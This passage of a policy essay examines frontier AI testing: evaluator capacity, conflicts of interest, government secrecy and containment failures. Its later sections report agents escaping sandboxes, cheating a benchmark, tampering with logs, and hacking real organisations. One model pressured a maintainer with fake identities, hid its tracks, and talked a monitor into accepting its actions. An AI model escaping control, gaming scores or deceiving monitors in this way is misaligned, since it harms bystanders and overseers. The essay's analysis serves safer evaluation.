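This timing problem is also a good argument for a central hub. Suppose five laboratories each release four major models per year. If each laboratory keeps its own full team of 48, they need 240 people in total, and each team spends only 12 weeks a year on launch tests. A hub of 96 could test all twenty models if no more than two needed testing at once. The laboratories would still need some testers of their own, because in-house teams also work on models during training.

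A hub would also need to build each test only once. IFP's larger budget for CAISI sets aside $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. Organisations that develop similar tests separately duplicate the more expensive work.

IFP expects finished tests can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for tests of general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, and METR's time-horizon measure is close to saturation, so METR is working on a second version. A simulated network or a set of chemistry questions may last longer, but a hub would still need people who can build new tests.

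A hub could become a bottleneck. If three models arrive at a hub with capacity for two, one laboratory has to wait up to three weeks, or the hub has to test all three less thoroughly. A staffing problem at the hub would also affect every laboratory, and CAISI lost two directors in about three months.

Private pay makes this more likely. A hub would train people in the skills that laboratories and METR want, and the laboratories could hire them away. IFP suggests using special federal pay authorities to exceed the normal limit for senior researchers. Even then, CAISI would have trouble matching a salary of $500,000 plus shares. An institute can offer other things, such as early access to several companies' models, which nobody gets by working for one laboratory. This may be enough to attract good people for a few years, but they probably won't stay for a whole career.

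### Is access still a bigger problem than staff?

In its early years METR admitted that it was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every top laboratory. But it thought outside testing was limited more by developers' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity or expertise. It thought this was especially true of work that took it little effort, such as commenting on a laboratory's safety policy or placing an employee inside the laboratory to observe.

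Access has improved a lot since then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes testing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and since October METR has had a team working inside Anthropic. METR's own capacity now matters more than access. METR concedes in its evaluator notice that its evaluations don't yet have the scale, reliability and speed to play a formal part in regulation. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes heavy investment in hiring, and the $71 million in new commitments should pay for more hiring.

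Embedded work takes a lot of people. If METR placed six employees at each of those four companies, it would need 24, which could be from an eighth to almost half of its staff.

METR's old remark still fits the government institutes better than it fits METR. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. With twice the staff, it could have run more tests in that time, but not a study that needs a month. METR now seems to be limited about equally by access and staff, at least at the companies that have given it access.

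### How governments borrow capacity

Institutes don't have to employ every expert they use. AISI has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. IFP expects CAISI to develop many of its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security. CAISI could also borrow staff from other agencies or sell them its evaluations, though IFP considers these stopgaps too small to support even a minimal CAISI.

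Testing software is easier to share than skilled testers. METR runs its tests with AISI's Inspect. It has also published Hawk, its own system for running them at large scale, and at least one government unit can use Hawk.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, is an example of the government borrowing expertise from a company. CAISI and Scale AI created it under a joint research and development agreement. Experts selected the questions, which cover molecular design, synthesis and the handling of information, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale and CAISI kept the questions away from the models because a model can learn to pass a widely available test without getting better at chemistry.

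The models that Scale tested differed significantly from the experts in judging how dangerous a question was. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern, FedScoop reported.

The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. The top score of about 67% doesn't show how much a novice could achieve with the model's help, or whether the model's mistakes would ruin the attempt. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about. Such tests would save CAISI a lot of work, but CAISI would still need chemists, its own or another agency's, to decide which of the correct answers are dangerous.

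## Who pays the testers, and who decides what is published?

Even testers with enough skill, staff and access can have reasons to go easy on a model or keep quiet about what they find. Those reasons vary by type of tester, and governments have some of their own.

### Six sources of bias

Employment is the most obvious conflict of interest. An in-house tester's salary and promotion depend on the company, and owning company shares makes the conflict worse, because a delayed launch can reduce their value. Contracted testers have a similar conflict because the laboratory pays their fees. A firm could still write a harsh report, but it probably hopes the laboratory will hire it again.

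Testers who take no money from a laboratory may still depend on it for access to its models. A nonprofit, or a government institute that relies on voluntary access, might not get the next model if it embarrasses the laboratory. Shared friends and beliefs can also bias testers without their noticing. They may accept a former colleague's explanation too easily, or look only for the dangers that they and the laboratory's staff already worry about. Politicians can also tell a government institute what to test and what to publish, and can choose who runs it.

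The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each source affects each kind of tester.

| | In-house team | Contracted tester | Nonprofit such as METR | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Strong | Some, if staff want jobs at the laboratory | Some, for the same reason | Some, for the same reason |
| Fees | None beyond salary | Strong | None from AI companies, in METR's case | None |
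| Hope of being hired again | None | Strong | Weak | None |
| Dependence on access | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong where access is voluntary |
| Shared friends and beliefs | Strong | Varies | Strong | Some, since several leaders came from laboratories |
| Political direction | Weak | Weak, unless the government is also a client | Weak | Strong |

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to guard against some of these biases with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly stop the competitor from controlling them. It also allows an evaluator's donors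 to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with a story about a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company, leaves the company, and founds an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, she offers him a job there at four times his salary. The story is exaggerated, but the job offer is realistic. AISI's top technical salary is well below METR's starting salary for an evaluator, so a favorable report on a laboratory's model could lead to a much better-paid career.

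The forum could close most of these gaps by rewriting its standard. It can't do much about future access, as Bak-Coleman also points out, because the company decides whom to invite back.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how much payment matters comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which sent its readings to the state regulator.

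The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years, starting in 2009. The rest carried on as before. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same flat fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
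3. Technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were inventing figures rather than measuring badly.

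A clean report was weak evidence that a plant complied with the limit. If every violation the auditors reported was real, 52% of all plants broke the limit but passed. Since 93% of plants passed, about 56% (52/93) of the plants with a clean report were over the limit. That is only three percentage points lower than the 59% rate among all plants.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. With a reduction of that size at the same plants, the share of violators among plants that passed would fall from 56% to about 20%. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

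### What carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that people who check a company's work will bias their findings in its favor when the company chooses and pays them, which should worry anyone who relies on contracted red teamers. But the researchers introduced random assignment, the fee pool and repeat measurements together, so their results can't show how well a pool would work alone. Some proposed AI laws include a pool, but if laboratories still chose their testers, it would leave out random assignment, a major part of what Duflo and colleagues tried.

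Random assignment is harder in AI than in Gujarat, where many firms could measure smoke, because there are few qualified testers. If only two or three organisations can test a model for signs of scheming, each will soon be assigned to the same laboratory again, and both the tester and the laboratory will expect this.

Repeat measurements can deter cheating even if they cover only a small share of the work. Suppose inspectors recheck one reading in five, chosen at random. If an auditor fakes five readings, the chance that the inspectors will recheck at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A government institute without the staff to repeat all of a laboratory's own tests could similarly rerun a random sample of them.

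AI tests are harder to recheck than pollution readings in Gujarat, where an inspector could hold a probe in the same chimney. Someone rechecking an AI test needs the same version of the model, with the same tools and computing budget. Even a willing developer can get this wrong, as OpenAI did when it gave AISI a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5. Many AI findings are also matters of judgement, with no legal limit to compare them with. Two honest teams can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was scheming.

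Gujarat's reforms also had legal backing, since plants had to let auditors in and the regulator could punish those that broke the limit. A fee pool for AI testers would address the pressure from fees and some of the pressure from wanting to be hired again, but it would not guarantee access to models. An evaluator paid entirely by the state might still hold back criticism if the laboratory could refuse to show it the next model.

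### Accenture and its client

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the features that Duflo and colleagues removed, because Anthropic chose the firm and will pay it directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, but says neither exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

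Accenture's half would average $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's usual budget and 20 times CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million. Not all of it will pay for testing, but the amount shows why Anthropic didn't wait for a public fund, since Parliament or Congress would probably have needed years to agree on that much.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger conflict of interest than the fee. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group with a practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. So Accenture makes money by persuading other companies to adopt the product it is going to evaluate, and a very damaging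 report would make that harder.

Financial auditing has had a similar problem. Enron's auditor also earned large consulting fees from the company, and after Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accenture's position is a little different because it both sells services to its client and sells that client's product to others, but the reason for a separation is the same.

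Accenture is at least not tied to one laboratory. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). With annual revenue of about $70 billion, it could also survive losing Anthropic as a client. Accenture's size probably matters less to the people at Faculty, its AI business, who will do the work and whose careers may depend on this contract. And a firm that sells both companies' models has an interest in customers trusting AI generally, which gives it a reason not to report an alarming flaw that both models share.

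In October Anthropic said that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole may pass that test, which doesn't obviously rule out a firm with a large business built on the product it evaluates. A stricter rule could require Accenture to separate the pay and management of its evaluators from the part of the firm that sells Claude.

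### METR's friends and funders

METR, by contrast, accepts no money from AI companies, and with $71 million in recent commitments, it has little need for it. Its critics worry more about its staff's personal connections and beliefs than about its funding.

Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, based mainly on METR's own disclosure. METR wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under that standard.

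*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the same complaint about the whole field. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce, which is now evaluating OpenAI. The head of Guidelight, another organisation the paper examines, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a philanthropic funder. Many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI. Some of the movement's donors have also had close links to the AI industry.

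METR has partly answered this by disclosing the ties before anyone forced it to, and by explaining that it doesn't claim to audit anyone. Readers can use the disclosure to discount a report, but they can't tell by how much. Saying that it isn't an auditor doesn't help much either, because Amodei names METR as an example of the evaluators who would check his company's promises.

METR's record is a better defence. It disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had passed a warning threshold, and its staff found and publicly reported weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator protecting its friends could easily have been vaguer. Still, outsiders can't see the findings METR decided not to pursue, and the disagreement with Anthropic was mild.

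Shared beliefs may affect which questions METR asks more than how it answers them. Kalkar and colleagues quote other researchers who warn of an intellectual "monoculture", in which evaluators and laboratory staff have similar ideas about AI risk. Such a group might test thoroughly for whether a model deceives its developers but hardly check whether it treats benefit claimants unfairly. The group could also be too quick to see danger. Laboratories don't always mind that, since a report that a model is alarmingly capable can support the company's marketing and its proposals for new laws.

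Strict rules on friendships would exclude many qualified testers while the field is so small. Many of the people who can judge a frontier model learned to do so alongside the people they would be judging. METR could instead keep staff off reviews that involve close friends, former partners or recent employers. It could also invite someone with a different view of AI risk to write a dissent.

### What METR can publish about Anthropic

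Even an honest evaluator's report is of limited use to the public if the company can cut it. Under the October arrangement, METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

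The first test of these terms was METR's heavily redacted October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to ask what the redactions were based on. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December (White, 2026).

White's letter repeats METR's main findings. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Anthropic broadly agrees with both conclusions.

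But White declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

The concern about other developers justifies redacting the public version. If the danger is that AI research speeds up beyond anyone's control, publishing ways to speed it up would make things worse. But this is a weaker reason for refusing a parliamentary committee, which can read documents in private. MPs might leak, and few of them could assess the evidence themselves, but Anthropic could let AISI read the full report, and AISI could then tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. AISI already handles secrets from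 Anthropic that are at least as dangerous.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a general system along these lines:

- The company and a public oversight body would get the full report, and so would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something.
- Bodies settling a dispute would see the parts relevant to their case.
- Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.
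- Everyone would be able to read a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations.

Companies could respond to a report and dispute it, but any disagreement that remained would stay visible in the record.

No such oversight body exists for frontier AI in Britain or the US, so for now METR has to vouch for evidence that nobody else outside Anthropic can see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the report for that earlier review, in October 2025. Access to both makes METR's assurance more convincing, because METR can tell readers whether the missing passages would change their minds.

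Companies can also keep an entire test secret, which misleads people more than a redaction does. Readers can see a black bar and ask what is under it, as Byrne did. If a laboratory commissions five tests and mentions only the three that went well, readers don't know to ask about the other two. A public list of every outside test, with its dates and the name of the tester, would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker or a competitor.

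### Washington's unpublished framework

The US government has been more secretive than Anthropic about some of its testing. When officials finished the framework for testing frontier models in August, they decided not to publish it. According to The Next Web, the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not.

The companies under review know far more about the framework than outsiders do. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. The administration said it was also talking to "many more" companies. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, leaving other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess. Fortune's *Washington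 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that outsiders did not know which trusted partners would get the most powerful models early.

Testers have good reason to consult the companies they test, since a rule about handling model weights won't work if it doesn't fit how the laboratories store them. But it is strange to let three companies help shape the rules while their smaller competitors can't read them. A group of senators made a related complaint on 4 August, warning in a letter released by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models could make Chinese models look cheaper and more predictable.

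The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government quickly released 132 pages, but they disclosed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

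In September the government also reached an agreement with the group about the documents. But by November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had written that it would not produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A parliament may question an AI company that withholds a report, but in this case the office withholding the documents is part of the government that would normally ask the questions.

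### Did CAISI stop publishing?

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among those officials. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share results within the government.

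Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross on 26 June. He supported the NSA's new role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because published findings help other testers (Budd, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

But the halt was not complete in June. On 8 July CAISI published a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Later that month it published its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3 on NIST's website. Either officials allowed some exceptions, or the pause became stricter later in the summer.

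Both July reports were about Chinese models. If CAISI can publish the flaws it finds in foreign models but not in American ones, the public will get a lopsided picture even if every report is accurate. CAISI did fairly acknowledge GLM-5.2's strengths, judging it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with general abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

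CAISI's publications on Chinese models also seem to have become narrower. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) pointed out that Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. He cited press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered this. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

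Legitimate security concerns could explain some of this. A report on how well a model attacks networks may help attackers, and the executive order moved cyber testing towards classified work. But these concerns don't explain leaving out propaganda, or taking down documents about agreements the government had already announced. AISI works with similar secrets and published its unflattering evaluation of GPT-6 Astra less than a month after the model's release.

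### Governments have interests too

A government institute doesn't need a laboratory's money, but the government that runs it may want the laboratory to succeed. CAISI, for example, has an unusually explicit duty to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. The British government's interest is less explicit. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services, partly in the hope of attracting investment, while AISI was testing those models. Nothing suggests that AISI softened a finding as a result, but a minister who has just announced a partnership would not want AISI to report that the partner's new model is unsafe.

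Governments also buy AI, and a buyer can be a good tester because it suffers if the product fails. In May 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). But a buyer tests for what it wants, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for keeping limits on the military use of its models. A military tester might therefore count a refusal as a defect when a safety tester would count it as a success.

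Intelligence agencies have a sharper conflict of interest. When a model under test finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA can report it to the maker to fix or keep it for spying. The US government already has a formal process for deciding such cases, but frontier models could make them far more common. Developers and the public would have to trust an agency with an interest in attacking software to give honest advice about defending it.

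Political control is the conflict that has had the most visible effect so far. A new president changed CAISI's purpose in 2025, and the White House removed a director over his ties to Anthropic in 2026. In Britain, a new prime minister moved AISI into his own office. A public tester can't replace its government the way a private tester can replace a lost client.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed this to The Information, which also reported that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally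 to a White House office.

Critics told the news agency that this could let officials alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. An institute that can warn the president directly may get more done than one that publishes reports nobody in power reads. AISI's directors perhaps hoped for the same direct influence when they wrote to Burnham, but they also published their letter so the public could compare their advice with what the prime minister did.

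Control over American testing has become more concentrated under Cairncross. His office asked laboratories to withhold models from AISI and refused to release the framework documents. He reportedly helped to stop CAISI's public reports and would now supervise some of its senior staff. He may have had a sound security reason each time, but the people best placed to check increasingly report to him.

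## Can the tests themselves cause harm?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each ran hacking tests in 2026 in which models attacked real companies or people. The known damage was small, but that was partly luck. A tester who can't contain a model adds to the danger, and a public institute can fail to contain one as easily as a private firm can.

### Why these tests are risky

To test a model's hacking ability, testers usually switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let it work alone for hours. They instruct it to break into a computer, so a simple mistake about which computer is the target can harm a bystander.

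A realistic test also needs a realistic network. Real attackers download software and look things up, so a model without internet access may seem weaker than it is. But a good imitation of a company looks much like a real one, and a model that reaches a real company may treat it as part of the exercise. Anthropic concedes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a test network full of fictional companies can look low-risk because nothing in it is real. An advanced agent is still a substantial threat if it can get out of the test network.

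### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had tried to seal off its agents, but they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated with two METR staff, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. During this period they also broke into Hugging Face.

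iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not notice the break-in for a week, until well after the threat was contained. The break-in later influenced what OpenAI asked its embedded evaluators to study.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. Irregular had built the test environments for all four.

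The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into one company's systems but stopped after identifying the company as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

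The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could easily have missed them too. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments and added live monitoring that can block a model's actions. Outside partners must now meet requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, during which employees may share confidential information.

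### AISI's attack on a software project

AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

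In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

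On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. AISI (2026) says that the incident caused no real-world harm.

AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. Before resuming most of its testing around 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

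### Containment failed in private and government tests

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Closed, but agents found a way out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Most serious known effect | Break-in at Hugging Face | Break-ins at several organisations, with some data copied or deleted | Attempted attack on a public software project |
| Time before the tester noticed | About a week, according to unnamed sources | Up to seven months | Three days at most |

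AISI took the biggest risk with internet access but noticed the problem fastest, and neither seems to have much to do with its being a government body. AISI describes internet access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations, and any company can install a network alarm. AISI had no monitoring for the test itself, so it was also lucky that the agent used a route its general security monitoring would flag. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

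Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the attacks. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, and AISI did not tell its agents to leave outsiders alone. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task.

But instructions don't always work. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the prompts had misled the models. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the targets were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive and attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

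Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI found something similar. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they report that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

Containment therefore has to work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Monitoring that depends on the model's written reasoning isn't enough either. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. The live monitors that can block actions reliably caught this behaviour. Testers also need to keep their logs out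 of the model's reach, since OpenAI's agents tried to alter theirs.

Sandboxes can also leak information. In April, the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

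The safest choice is to simulate everything the model touches, as AISI did in its September tests of GPT-6 Astra. But if a model attacks in a simulation because it thinks nothing is real, it is correct, which makes the attack harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway. That seems wise, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse for attacking real targets.

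### Standards, reporting and liability

Governments had already begun writing shared standards. On 23 July, two days before AISI's agents began attacking outsiders, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from a network of ten members, including the UK and the US. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans for practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not want them to be compulsory for developers.

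Before a laboratory switches off a model's filters for any tester, including a government, it could require some of the steps in the Australian guidance. It could check, for example, that the tester has limited an agent's permissions, uses credentials that expire quickly and has rehearsed an emergency shutdown.

Faster reporting might have prevented AISI's incident. Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during testing, and AISI's incident with the same model began the next day. Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. If Anthropic had privately warned all of Mythos 5's testers on 24 July, AISI might have cut off internet access in time. AISI could also have taken more notice of OpenAI's disclosure, which came four days before its own incident began.

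The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. A reporting rule should cover government institutes and private testers as well as developers. It should also include near misses, because other testers needed to hear about AISI's worst case even though the maintainer's refusal kept it from doing harm.

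Deciding who should pay for the damage is harder. Irregular built the environments that Anthropic used, and neither company knew the connection was open. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as calling the incidents a "failure of operational security", and Anthropic handled the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Victims shouldn't have to depend on a company's willingness to accept responsibility. One possible rule would make whoever runs a test liable for harm outside it, and let them recover the cost from a vendor or developer by contract. A large laboratory could afford this, but a small nonprofit would need insurance or a promise from the developer to cover its liability.

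Liability could also discourage testers from looking for incidents, because each one they find might lead to a large claim. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching old records, and the victims it reached hadn't known about them. Lower penalties for prompt reporting and higher ones for concealment would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Where to keep access to unreleased models

Testers also have to keep intruders out of their systems. In March, according to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR runs such large tests that the extra use didn't stand out. In May it faced a longer campaign by attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left exposed a database containing some output from sensitive models, though it found no sign that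 anyone had read it.

METR (2026) had described careful precautions in February, including approved devices for most logins and limits on which models' transcripts each researcher could see. Smaller testers may well have weaker protection, and every new tester is another organisation to secure.

A central hub would reduce the number of places a model could be stolen from, but the hub itself would be much more attractive to thieves. Suppose every tester, including the hub, has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If only the hub has access to a given model, the chance that a breach exposes it is 2%. If five separate testers have access, the chance is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. So the hub is safer for that model unless it is almost five times as likely as a small tester to be breached. It might be, since it would attract the most capable spies, though it could also afford better defences.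 A breach at the hub could also expose every laboratory's models at once.

How much a thief gains depends on what the tester holds. Someone who steals a key to a model on the developer's servers can use the model only until the developer cancels the key, but nobody can cancel a stolen copy of the weights. A hub that tested everything remotely would therefore be a less valuable target than one that stored the models. Classified tests may require a copy on the government's own computers, so gathering many models in one place is most dangerous for those tests.

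Even when laboratories arrange their own tests, several can rely on the same contractor, and a weakness in its methods could affect all of them. According to a news report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test conducted by the contractor Irregular. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

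Even if nothing is stolen from a hub, it can fail by pausing its tests. If AISI had been the only body allowed to run the riskiest cyber tests, its pause would have stopped them everywhere for the five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

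## How can testing be divided between governments and private bodies?

Governments and private firms share safety testing in many industries, though in very different proportions. In US aviation, a federal agency employs more than a thousand people to certify and inspect aircraft. Companies selling radio devices usually deal with private testers, and the government mainly checks the testers. The reasons for these differences offer some guidance on dividing testing for AI.

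### Nine industries compared

Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in nine oversight regimes, eight American and one European. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each, they recorded who develops the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

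They found that governments do more of the work where an industry is more "critical". Criticality combines four factors, which they measured with rough public stand-ins:

| Factor | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| Possible harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of a relevant disaster in the UK's National Risk Register |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the international technical standards, and the share still in development |
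| Cost of checking a company's claims | How invasive the test is, from a check of the logic to an experiment in real use |
| Sensitivity of the information | How strictly government rules limit who may see it |

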